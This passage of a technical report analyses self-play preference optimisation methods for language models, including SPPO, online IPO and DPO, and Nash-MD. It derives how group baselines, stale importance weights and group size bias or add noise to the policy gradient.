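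When the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When the judge made random errors, SPO did about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues had expected this, since fitting a model to many comparisons averages out some of the noise. This result is probably the most relevant to language models, because human raters often disagree.

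### SPPO: win rates as regression targets

A method with a nearly identical name was designed for language models from the start. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, which begins from a classic rule for solving games by repeated play:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Here π_t is the policy at the start of round t and η is a step size. Nobody can apply the rule directly to a language model, because normalising it means summing over all possible responses. Taking logarithms, however, turns it into a target for each response:

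log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is the normalising sum. SPPO samples a group of responses from π_t, estimates each one's win rate w(y) from comparisons within the group, and fits the new policy by minimising the average of

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η (w(y) − 1/2))².

The 1/2 approximates (log Z)/η. Wu and colleagues justify it by assuming that each comparison is either a certain win or a certain loss, with equal probability. Even without that assumption, the approximation is good when η is small, because the average of P(y ≻ π_t) over the policy's own responses is exactly 1/2.

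At the start of a round π equals π_t, so the log-ratio is zero and the descent direction for one response is 2η s(y)(w(y) − 1/2). Averaging this over the group gives SPPO's first step, which is 2η times the group estimator. If w(y) includes a comparison of y with itself, which counts as 1/2, the step is multiplied by (G − 1)/G. Later steps in the round reuse the same responses and win rates, and each response's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its log-ratio approaches the target. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient method.

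Two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were trained with 60,000 prompts and a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Mistral reached a win rate of 28.5% and Llama reached 38.8%, adjusted for answer length. Both gained more than 11 points.

A regression target is only as accurate as the win rate used to compute it. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces a failure of SPPO to judges that assign confident wins between responses with nearly the same meaning. The loss then raises the probability of one phrasing and lowers that of the other for no good reason. The paper proposes neutralising the training signal for such pairs and pushing the model's internal representations of different responses apart.

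### Online IPO as a self-play gradient

IPO fits a fixed dataset of comparisons and has a fixed opponent. Calandriello and colleagues moved it online. Their method samples both responses from the current policy, has a preference model judge them, and takes a gradient step on the same loss, treating the sampling distribution as fixed. Their Proposition 4.2 shows that the expected step is the self-play gradient, including the KL penalty, up to a constant factor.

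To see why, write ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and h = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'). With probability P(y ≻ y') the judge picks y, and the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². Otherwise the judge picks y', and the loss is (−h − 1/(2β))². Averaging over the verdict and completing the square gives

(h − K(y, y')/β)² + a term that does not depend on π.

The gradient of h is s(y) − s(y'), so the descent direction is

(2/β) (s(y) − s(y')) [K(y, y') − β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))].

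This is the pairwise estimator times 4/β, with the bracket in place of K. The K part averages to g, as before. In the KL part, products such as s(y) ℓ(y') average to zero because y and y' are independent and scores have mean zero. What remains is −β E[s(y) ℓ(y)], the gradient of the KL penalty. The expected step is therefore 4/β times the regularised self-play gradient. (The published proof has 2/β because it counts only one of the two possible verdicts, but the constant merely rescales the learning rate.)

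The bracket is the advantage. Suppose β = 0.1 and the judge prefers y 80% of the time, so K = 0.3. The penalty brings the advantage to zero at h = 3, when the policy has raised the odds of y over y' about twentyfold compared with the reference model. Beyond that point, the update pushes those odds back down.

The updates from individual pairs do not all have to be zero, however. In the three-response cycle with a uniform reference model, the uniform policy is the equilibrium and has h = 0 for every pair. Each comparison between different responses still produces an update of the same size as before. These updates are zero only on average, so training stays noisy at the equilibrium.

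The other response also supplies a baseline for the penalty. Nash-MD's one-sided update subtracts βℓ(y) from the preference, so if both responses have drifted equally far from the reference model, it penalises y for the drift they share. The pairwise advantage subtracts only the difference, and the shared drift cancels. For a larger group, the same algebra gives response i the advantage

wᵢ − 1/2 − β (ℓ(yᵢ) − the average of ℓ over the other G − 1 responses),

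which is a leave-one-out baseline applied to the penalty.

Proposition 4.2 concerns averages. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that the match holds for every single sample. Let z be +1 if the judge picks y and −1 if it picks y'. The loss for that pair is (h − z/(2β))², and its descent direction is

(2/β) (s(y) − s(y')) [z/2 − βh].

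For a judge that only names winners, z/2 is the centred preference, so a REINFORCE implementation would compute the same thing from the same pair, up to a constant. The only other difference is that Tiapkin and colleagues clip the bracket to a fixed range for their proofs.

They interpret online IPO as a leave-one-out policy gradient with a group of two. This is exactly true of the KL term, but the preference term needs a different baseline. Treating the two win rates, p and 1 − p, as rewards and subtracting one from the other gives 2p − 1, which is twice K. The preference would then count double relative to the penalty, as if β were half as large. Subtracting 1/2 from each win rate, instead of the other win rate, avoids this.

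*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) replaces K(y, y') in the regression target with the difference between the two responses' win rates against an opponent policy µ, and proves that comparing both responses with one fresh sample from µ gives the right gradient on average. If µ is the current policy, the expected step is the same as online IPO's. This version needs three responses and two comparisons, but it allows any opponent.

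These results weaken Wu and colleagues' argument that SPPO outperforms IPO because it is closely related to the policy gradient. When IPO trains on fresh samples, it is a policy gradient too, so any advantage SPPO has over it must come from something else, such as using more than two responses to estimate a win rate.

Experiments give some support to updating both responses. In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation test, with a 770-million-parameter model, online IPO's summaries beat Nash-MD's 62% of the time. Nash-MD also used a different opponent, which could also have affected the result. However, a variant of IPO that drew both responses from the same kind of blended policy as Nash-MD still beat Nash-MD 61% of the time. But the best settings for the two methods differed widely, so lower variance may not fully explain the result.

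### Online DPO ends up elsewhere

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks like a close relative of IPO. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best KL-penalised policy satisfies r(y) = βℓ(y) plus a constant. DPO puts βℓ(y) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and minimises −log σ(βh) for each pair of winner and loser, with no separate reward model. If the pairs come from the current policy, the expected descent direction for a pair is

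β (s(y) − s(y')) [P(y ≻ y') − σ(βh)].

In online IPO, the bracket is P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − βh. It equals the DPO bracket when h = 0, so both methods start from the reference model in the direction of the self-play gradient. After that, DPO regularizes the policy less. For small h, its σ(βh) term is about 1/2 + βh/4, so the regularization is only a quarter as strong as IPO's for the same β. For large h, it levels off because σ never exceeds 1.

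The table shows the difference in an example with two responses and a uniform reference model. Each entry is how often the final policy writes the better response.

| Judge prefers the better response | Online IPO, β = 1 | Online IPO, β = 0.25 | Online DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 52.5% | 59.9% | 60% |
| 80% | 57.4% | 76.9% | 80% |
| 95% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 95% |
| Always | 62.2% | 88.1% | 100% |

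IPO with a quarter of DPO's β nearly reproduces DPO for mild preferences, but not for strong ones. Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of β for each method and found that 1 worked best for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, which is about the expected ratio of one to four. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore mostly compares different amounts of regularisation.

In general, online DPO can stop only at a policy whose implied Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's win rate, meaning that P(y ≻ π) equals the average of σ(β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))) over the policy's own responses y'. Online DPO is in this sense standard RLHF with a reward model refitted continuously to fresh samples. Calandriello and colleagues prove that for two responses, this stopping condition holds at the equilibrium of the regularised game only if the judge is indifferent. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry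 model, the standard RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference model, preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, but the uniform policy is still a stationary point of both methods.

It is much less clear which method trains better language models. In Calandriello and colleagues' test, online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time. When Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, online DPO won 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant margin. Online DPO diverged on a synthetic game with non-transitive preferences, and they attribute this to its not being designed to solve such games. The Gemma result suggests either that realistic preferences are close enough to Bradley–Terry for this limitation not to matter, or that tuning matters more.

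### Do SPPO and Nash-MD reduce to DPO?

In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) argues that many of these distinctions are illusory. He presents an algorithm, Opal, that rewrites a preference loss in a standard form based on the margin, the difference between two responses' scores. Ten of 33 methods, including SPPO and Nash-MD, end up in the same form as DPO. Gaikwad concludes that switching from DPO to SPPO "does not change the optimization target".

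For SPPO, the published loss contradicts this. For a single pair with a definite winner, let a be βℓ for the winner and b be βℓ for the loser, with β = 1/η and π_t as the reference. Wu and colleagues give the loss as (a − ½)² + (b + ½)², which can be rearranged as

½ (a − b − 1)² + ½ (a + b)².

The first term is an IPO loss, up to the scale of β. The second depends on a + b, so no function of the margin a − b can reproduce it. For example, one policy might have a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and another a = −1 and b = −2. The margin is 1 in both cases, so DPO gives them the same loss. SPPO's loss is 0 for the first policy and 4.5 for the second policy, which has made even the winning response less likely. Wu and colleagues added this penalty because DPO can widen the gap between two responses without making the better one more probable.

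Gaikwad's worked example misses the extra term because it assigns DPO's margin to SPPO "after simplification" without showing the steps. The classification is also hard to reconcile with Opal's own rules. Opal puts IPO in a separate class from DPO because IPO uses a squared loss, but SPPO uses one too. It classifies GRPO and RLOO as irreducible because their treatment of a pair depends on the rest of the group, but SPPO's estimated win rates also depend on the rest of the group. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes SPPO more faithfully, as using a squared loss to imitate the general preference P(y ≻ π_t) without needing a Bradley–Terry model.

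Nash-MD is a policy gradient method, a class that Gaikwad places outside Opal's scope. In the two-response table, the difference between the responses' win rates is the same against every opponent, so Nash-MD ends at the same policy as online IPO, however it blends its opponent. If the judge prefers one response 80% of the time and β = 1, Nash-MD produces that response 57% of the time, while DPO produces it 80% of the time.

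Gaikwad's definition of equivalence is looser than this, since it only requires two methods to rank responses in the same order. Even by that definition, DPO and Nash-MD are not equivalent for some preferences. In the previous section's example, A is the majority favourite, but B has a higher average win rate because most of the sampled responses are a third one that B always beats. With a uniform reference model, DPO trained on a large enough fixed dataset of such samples ranks B first, but the equilibrium that Nash-MD approximates in self-play ranks A first when the KL penalty is small.

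The claim holds for the first step. Starting from the reference model, a single labelled pair moves the model in exactly the same direction under DPO, IPO and SPPO, up for the winner and down for the loser by equal amounts. A short training run with a small learning rate could easily make the three methods look interchangeable.

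## How group baselines change the expected gradient

Code written for GRPO or RLOO takes one reward per response and subtracts a baseline from it, so the easiest way to train on preferences is to give that code win rates as rewards. The group estimator subtracts the constant 1/2 from each win rate, which never changes the expected gradient. GRPO and RLOO instead compute their baselines from the rewards in the group, and these rewards depend on one another when they are win rates. If y₁ beats y₂, the same verdict raises the reward of y₁ and lowers the reward of y₂.

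A strong response lowers the win rates of the responses it is compared with, and the average of those win rates is its leave-one-out baseline. The usual proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged requires the baseline to be independent of the response, so the proof fails here even for a leave-one-out baseline. The size and direction of the error depend on the kind of comparison that produced the rewards.

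### One calculation for all pairwise rewards

Let k(y, y') be any function of two responses, and let the reward of response i be its average over the rest of the group:

rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} k(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Win rates correspond to k(y, y') = P(y ≻ y'). The expected update should follow g = E[s(y) k(y, y')], where y and y' are drawn independently from the policy. It does so without a baseline, because each term in rᵢ has expectation g when multiplied by s(yᵢ).

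Subtracting the group mean r̄ removes E[r̄ s(yᵢ)] from the expected update. The response's own reward makes up 1/G of r̄ and contributes g/G. Every other reward rⱼ involves yᵢ in exactly one term, k(yⱼ, yᵢ)/(G − 1). Its remaining terms are independent of yᵢ and contribute nothing, because scores average to zero. There are G − 1 such rewards, so together they contribute h/G, where

h = E[s(y) k(y', y)]

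is g with the two responses swapped inside k. The expected update with the group-mean baseline is therefore

g − (g + h)/G.

The leave-one-out advantages are always G/(G − 1) times the group-mean advantages, so their expected update is g − h/(G − 1).

The remaining unknown, h, depends on k. If k depends only on the scored response, then k(y', y) does not depend on y, so h = 0. If k is symmetric, swapping y and y' leaves it unchanged, so h = g. For an antisymmetric preference, P(y' ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ y'), so h = −g. The table shows the factor by which each baseline multiplies g.

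| Pairwise function k(y, y') | Example | Group mean | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on y alone | Whether y is correct | (G − 1)/G | 1 |
| Symmetric | Whether y and y' give the same answer | (G − 2)/G | (G − 2)/(G − 1) |
| Antisymmetric preference | Whether y beats y' | 1 | G/(G − 1) |

The last row is derived in this report; the 2026 papers discussed below work with other kinds of reward. The same result follows more simply from the fact that win rates in a fully compared group always average 1/2. The group mean is therefore a constant, and subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean instead makes the expected gradient too large. With scalar rewards, by contrast, leave-one-out is exact and the group mean shrinks the gradient.

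The rows are also consistent with one another. A scalar reward r(y) is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(r(y) + r(y')), and an antisymmetric part, ½(r(y) − r(y')), and each part supplies half of the gradient. The scalar factor should therefore be the average of the factors for the two parts, (G − 2)/G and 1, which is (G − 1)/G.

The factor is 1 only if every pair is compared and the judge is antisymmetric. If the judge skips some pairs, or favours whichever response comes first, the win rates may not average 1/2. Subtracting the constant 1/2 instead of the group's mean win rate leaves the expected gradient unchanged even in those cases.

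### A group of four

Suppose a group contains responses A, B, C and D. A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. B beats C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.7, and C beats D with probability 0.6. A's win rate is (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8.

| Response | Win rate | Advantage, group mean | Leave-one-out baseline | Advantage, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
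| B | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.489 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.400 | −0.100 | 0.533 | −0.133 |
| D | 0.267 | −0.233 | 0.578 | −0.311 |

The group mean is 0.5. A has the lowest leave-one-out baseline, 0.400, because comparisons with A lowered the other three responses' scores. D has the highest, because comparisons with D raised the others' scores. Both effects increase the magnitude of the advantages, each of which is 4/3 of the advantage computed with the group mean.

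The same ratio of 4/3 appeared earlier for four responses with scalar rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The leave-one-out advantages were unbiased in that case, but here the group-mean advantages are. The ratio is 4/3 for any four rewards, so we can't use it to decide which baseline is right, which depends on how the rewards were produced.

The overshoot is largest for pairs. If one response beats the other 80% of the time, leave-one-out gives advantages of 0.6 and −0.6 instead of 0.3 and −0.3. In the earlier toy case, where the policy produces A with probability 1/4, the expected update becomes 0.1125, twice the correct 0.056.

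### When a factor is harmless

Multiplying the whole gradient by a single factor only rescales the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam cancel most of this effect because they divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size. A team that trains on pure win rates with groups of eight can use RLOO's baseline and probably won't notice that the gradient is 14% larger.

Varying group sizes require more care. If the software drops unfinished responses, some prompts may keep eight responses and others only two. The leave-one-out baseline then multiplies the gradient by 8/7 for groups of eight and by 2 for groups of two, so prompts with many unfinished responses count for more. With the group mean, the factor is 1 at every size.

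Group baselines become a problem when the reward sums terms whose expected gradients they scale by different factors. Suppose the reward includes the KL penalty, giving wᵢ − β log(π(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ)). Subtracting the group mean leaves the preference term unchanged and multiplies the penalty by (G − 1)/G. A leave-one-out baseline multiplies the preference term by G/(G − 1) and leaves the penalty unchanged. With either baseline, the policy trains as if β were (G − 1)/G of its stated value, which is 1.6% too low for groups of 64, 12.5% too low for groups of eight and half the stated value for pairs. The result for pairs is the same factor of two that appeared when online IPO was read as a leave-one-out method.

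A diversity bonus makes the mismatch worse. Suppose the reward also subtracts the share of the group that gave the same answer. At G = 4, subtracting the group mean then leaves all of the preference term, three quarters of the penalty and half of the diversity bonus in the expected gradient. Changing the learning rate can't restore the intended balance, because it scales all three terms equally.

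### Agreement rewards and sharpening

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, ran into this problem with mathematics questions that have a checkable answer. Let q(a) be the probability that the model's final answer is a, and let a* be the correct one. Ordinary training maximises q(a*), the accuracy of a single sample. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic forecast is, equals 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)² here, so

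q(a*) = ½ Brier + ½ Σ q(a)².

The sum Σ q(a)² is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. Fan calls half of this sum the sharpening term, because it grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Sharpening is harmful when the model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart. Suppose 70% of the problems have answer A and 30% have answer B. Always answering A gives the best accuracy, but then the model never samples B and has no correct B answers to learn from. The Brier score is best when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

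Fan found signs of sharpening in a real run. After 150 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 51.5% to 55.7%. But the chance that at least one of 16 samples was correct was still 83.6%, and on a harder set of competition problems that chance had fallen from 56.7% to 53.7%.

Fan's method, PSPO, removes the sharpening term for most of training. It gives a response a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the share of the other samples that gave the same answer. Correctness depends on one response and agreement is symmetric, so by the table, the group mean should multiply the correctness gradient by (G − 1)/G and the agreement gradient by (G − 2)/G. Fan's Theorem 2 gives the same factors. The proof uses the same count of terms, in which a sample enters its own agreement share and that of every other sample.

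Subtracting the group mean shrinks the agreement term more than the correctness term, so part of the sharpening returns. The returning part has a weight of 1/(G − 1) relative to the Brier term, or about 14% for groups of eight. In groups of two, the sharpening returns in full, because both samples get the same agreement deduction and subtracting the group mean cancels it. For groups of three or more, multiplying the centred correctness by G/(G − 1) and the centred agreement by G/(G − 2) corrects the problem.

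In Fan's simulations with groups of eight, the correction mattered most where the model could not tell the problems in a class apart. There, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 samples from 85.8% to 90.3%, compared with 64.5% for GRPO. Single-sample accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.6%, as expected from a less concentrated model. In two other settings, where the model could learn to separate the problems, the correction added only about one percentage point to the 16-sample figure. The simulations used small linear models choosing among five answers, and Fan had not yet trained a large language model with PSPO.

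### Rewards for matching a distribution

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, wanted a model to sample from a distribution described in its prompt, as it must when simulating survey respondents. Models can be bad at this. When prompted to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

Their reward for a response with outcome x is twice the difference between x's target probability and its share among the other responses. Without a baseline, the expected update is exact gradient descent on Σ (π(x) − q(x))², where π(x) is now the model's probability of outcome x and q(x) is the target. This sum is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between distributions, in the special case where only identical outcomes count as similar. Subtracting the group mean multiplies that update by (G − 1)/G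 and adds 1/G times the gradient of Σ π(x)², which pushes the model to concentrate its probability on fewer outcomes. The added term is Fan's leftover sharpening term in another setting.

The same effect appears in video generation. Li, Jia and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings*, trained models that continue a scene from one frame. A frame may not determine whether a falling cloth will touch an object, and perhaps 60% of valid continuations show contact. If the reward is agreement with the single recorded continuation, the model does best by always showing contact. Their method, SibPO, also subtracts agreement with the other videos generated from the same frame, called siblings. In the simplest version of the method, either kind of mean baseline reduces the weight of the sibling term, relative to the term for the recorded continuation, to (G − 2)/(G − 1)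 of what it should be.

The formulas in all three papers predict the same shift. The table shows where training would converge if the target were 70% A and 30% B and the model could represent any distribution.

| Group size | Share of A, group-mean baseline | Share of A if each response also counts itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| 64 | 70.3% | 70.6% |

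The last column covers an easy programming mistake: measuring an outcome's share over the whole group, including the response being scored. The response's match with itself adds only a constant, but its matches with other responses now have (G − 1)/G of their former weight. Arabi and colleagues show that this nearly doubles the concentrating term.

With more outcomes, the group mean can push the probabilities of the rarest ones to zero. Arabi and colleagues prove that the total shift is at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. This limit is 0.016 for their groups of 64. They keep the group mean, and their results support that choice. On most of the training distributions, the median error beyond ordinary sampling noise fell from 0.477 to 0.101, which is still several times the largest possible shift.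 Most of the remaining error came from distributions on which the model's samples were too spread out, whereas the baseline makes samples less spread out.

Li and colleagues tested the choice of baseline directly, with groups of eight. Switching to the group mean raised the error in the predicted landing times of falling objects only slightly, from 0.241 to 0.243. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the test used the full version of SibPO, which gives extra weight to rare outcomes. Theory predicts almost no bias in that version. A 65% outcome would settle at 65.1%, compared with 67.5% in the simplest version.

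Subtracting the group mean can make the gradient zero. The obvious way to train for a distribution is to score the whole group on how well it matches the target and give every response that score. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't train. In a ten-step pilot by Arabi and colleagues, the gradient was exactly zero at every step. If developers added a bonus for the whole group's diversity to a preference reward, differences in win rate would still train the policy, but the bonus would have no effect.

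### Baselines that leave the response out

The general fix is to compute each response's baseline as if that response had never been sampled. For yᵢ, Li and colleagues remove it from the group, recompute the other responses' rewards using only their comparisons with one another, and average those rewards. This baseline depends only on the other responses, so the ordinary baseline proof applies for any k. The method needs at least three responses but no new comparisons.

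This recipe is correct for every row of the earlier table. For scalar rewards, deleting yᵢ does not change the other rewards, so the recipe gives the usual leave-one-out baseline. For agreement, it reproduces Fan's factor of G/(G − 2). For preferences, it gives 1/2, because the remaining responses still share one win per comparison. In the group of four, deleting A leaves B, C and D with win rates of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35. Their average is 0.50, whereas the naive leave-one-out baseline for A was 0.40.

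Some rewards fit no row of that table and require the recipe. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train a model to maximise the best reward among K samples, which suits tasks where a user can try several answers and keep one. The reward for each response is its expected improvement, the average amount by which it exceeds the best of K − 1 others, counting zero when it does not. For K = 2 this is a pairwise reward with k(y, y') = max(r(y) − r(y'), 0), which is neither symmetric nor antisymmetric.

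With scalar rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0 again and K = 2, the expected improvements are 8/3, 2/3, 0 and 0. The second response scores only 2/3 partly because it is compared with the first, so the first response has lowered its own baseline. Takashiro and colleagues correct this with a "leave-two-out" baseline. To build the baseline for response i, they score every other response j against a group that contains neither i nor j.

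| Reward | Expected improvement | Advantage, leave-one-out | Advantage, leave-two-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.11 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.11 | −1.00 |

The two columns of advantages are not proportional, so here the wrong baseline changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

Both columns sum to zero. This is automatic for leave-one-out, and Takashiro and colleagues prove it for leave-two-out in every group. For pairwise rewards, it holds because the comparison of yⱼ with yₗ enters the baselines of the other G − 2 responses, and these contributions add up to what the comparison contributes to the rewards. The method needs K to be smaller than the group size, and its running time grows with the square of the group size.

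In experiments, adding the baseline cut the variance of the gradient by 77.4% on average while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On five mathematics benchmarks, it improved the average rate of finding a correct answer in 256 tries by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison was with expected improvements without a baseline, so these gains measure the benefit of having one, not the harm the biased leave-one-out version would have done.

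### Stale opponents

So far the responses have come from the current policy, π. When PPO or GRPO reuses a batch, the responses come from an older policy, π_old. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by its importance weight, ρ(y) = π(y)/π_old(y). For scalar rewards this restores the correct expectation, and Han and Hu confirm that an independent baseline still does not change the expected gradient when the weights are exact.

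A comparison contains two stale responses, and the usual weight corrects only the one being scored. With both responses drawn from π_old,

E[ρ(y) s(y) K(y, y')] = Σ π(y) s(y) (P(y ≻ π_old) − 1/2).

This is the gradient of P(π ≻ π_old), the objective for a fixed opponent. The self-play gradient would have π in place of π_old on the right.

This difference can make up the entire gradient. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, suppose π_old gave the three responses probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the policy has since become uniform. The self-play gradient is then zero, but against the old samples C still wins 62% of its comparisons and B only 38%. The weighted update therefore keeps raising C's probability and lowering B's, which moves the policy past the equilibrium.

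An old opponent has a milder effect under Bradley–Terry preferences, because it changes the margins between responses but not their order. In SPPO, using an old opponent is correct, because the update rule uses win rates against the policy from the start of the round.

Weighting the opponent as well, with ρ(y) ρ(y') s(y) K(y, y'), restores the self-play gradient in expectation. The weights should multiply the centred preference K, because weighted win rates no longer average 1/2 and subtracting their group mean brings back a bias, which here is not a simple factor. Noise is the larger problem, because a response's weight is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more probable, the weight is about 145, and the product for two such responses is about 21,000. Fresh samples, or fewer gradient steps per batch, are probably the better remedy.

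Developers usually limit large weights by truncating or clipping them. Han and Hu show that the weighted scores then no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the update. If the rewards are win rates, subtracting 1/2 from them therefore changes the update too.

In the earlier toy case, A beats B 80% of the time. Suppose the old policy wrote A with probability 1/4 and the current one writes it with probability 1/2. The exact importance weights are then 2 for A and 2/3 for B, and the expected update against the old opponent is 0.075 in favour of A, whether or not 1/2 is subtracted from the win rates. If the code clips the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, raw win rates give an update of −0.019, which pushes the policy away from A, the better response. Subtracting 1/2 from the win rates first gives an update of 0.056, which pushes the policy towards A.

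Han and Hu recommend using the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which stays the same when a constant is added to the reward. The old policy's average win rate against itself is exactly 1/2, so subtracting 1/2 from the reward gives that covariance when one weight covers the whole response. If the code clips a separate weight for each token, it must also subtract, at each position, the average weighted score over all the tokens the model could have written there.

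## How group size and comparison noise affect variance

The right baseline makes the gradient estimate correct on average, but each training step uses a single draw, which can be far from the true gradient or even point in the wrong direction. The typical error depends on how many responses each group contains and on whether the judge outputs a probability or only a winner. Variance here means the expected squared distance between the gradient estimate and its mean.

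### Two equally likely responses

Suppose a policy writes A or B with probability 1/2 each, and A beats B 80% of the time. The only parameter is the log-odds of A, so s(A) = 1/2 and s(B) = −1/2. Two independent samples differ half the time, and when they do, s(y)K(y, y') is 0.15 whichever response comes first. The true gradient is therefore 0.075. The table gives the variance of three estimators with this mean.

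| Estimator | Exact preference probabilities | Yes/no verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, not centred | 0.0681 | 0.1194 |
| One-sided, centred | 0.0056 | 0.0569 |
| Pairwise | 0.0056 | 0.0256 |

Without centring, the one-sided estimate is 0.25 when both samples are A and −0.25 when both are B, although neither pair gives any information about which response is better. Subtracting 1/2 from the preference probability makes both estimates zero and cuts the variance by a factor of 12.

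Yes/no verdicts bring some of that noise back. A judge that has to choose between two copies of A picks one at random, and the centred one-sided estimator turns this random choice into an update of 0.25 or −0.25. The pairwise estimator multiplies the verdict by s(y) − s(y'), which is zero for identical responses, so these pairs produce no update.

Language models rarely write the same long response twice, but the saving doesn't depend on that. The sufficient condition that Calandriello and colleagues give for the pairwise estimator's lower variance is, leaving out the KL penalty,

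E[s(y) · s(y') K(y, y')²] ≥ 0.

With yes/no verdicts, K is always 1/2 or −1/2, so K² is always 1/4. The expectation is then a quarter of E[s(y)] · E[s(y')], which is zero. Every policy therefore meets the condition with equality, and the pairwise variance is exactly half the difference between the one-sided variance and ‖g‖². In the example, that is (0.0569 − 0.0056)/2 = 0.0256.

With exact probabilities, the left-hand side is −0.01125 in the example, so the condition fails, and the two centred estimators have the same variance. Updating both responses is therefore most useful when the judge reports only which response won, as human raters usually do.

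### Separating the sources of noise

In larger groups, every response takes part in several comparisons, so the terms being averaged are not independent. A standard tool for such averages is the Hoeffding decomposition, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Let h(y, y') be the function that the group estimator averages over pairs, with mean g. Let h₁(y) be its average when one response is fixed at y and the other is random. Then

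estimate = g + (2/G) Σᵢ (h₁(yᵢ) − g) + remainder.

The middle term adds up separate contributions from the G responses, and its variance falls as 1/G. The remainder contains whatever depends on a particular pair of responses, and its variance falls faster, as 1/(G(G − 1)). The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to scalar rewards, where h(y, y') = ½(s(y) − s(y'))(r(y) − r(y')). Let V be the policy's true mean reward on the prompt. Averaging over y' gives

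2(h₁(y) − g) = s(y)(r(y) − V) − g.

The right-hand side is the error of plain REINFORCE with V as its baseline. To leading order, a leave-one-out baseline is therefore as good as a critic that gives V exactly, which Zhou and colleagues call the oracle property. The remainder comes from estimating V from the group.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked out that price exactly in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. For B prompts with G responses each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

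c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, and c₂ is the noise that would remain within a prompt even with a perfect critic. The constant c₃ is the average over prompts of E‖s(y)‖² Var(r(y)) + ‖g‖², where g is the gradient for that prompt.

On five reasoning tasks, Gong and colleagues measured c₃/c₂ at between 0.91 and 1.01. Replacing a perfect critic with the group's own baseline therefore increases the within-prompt variance by a fraction of about 1/(G − 1). The increase is about 100% for pairs, 14% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64.

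Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they measured gradients on 500 arithmetic questions, using three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight, the error was already close to the perfect critic's, and with groups of 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable. The error was larger without a baseline at every group size.

They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better. This result assumes a response's squared score norm, ‖s(y)‖², is uncorrelated with its reward. The two are probably correlated in language models because, as Han and Hu noted, a response's length is related to both. The oracle property does not need this assumption.

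### The best group size for scalar rewards

If a training step can afford N responses in total, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Substituting B = N/G into the error formula and multiplying by N gives

c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1).

The first term grows with G because the step covers fewer prompts, and the last one shrinks because each prompt gets a better baseline. The sum is smallest at

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

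which Gong and colleagues call the GRPO scaling law. Zhou and colleagues had derived √(c₃/c₁) from an upper bound, which differs by a single response. They call the optimum universal because N does not appear in it. It does depend on the model and the task, as the measurements by Gong and colleagues partway through training show.

| Task | c₃/c₁ | G* |
|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7.0 | 3.6 |
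| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7.4 |
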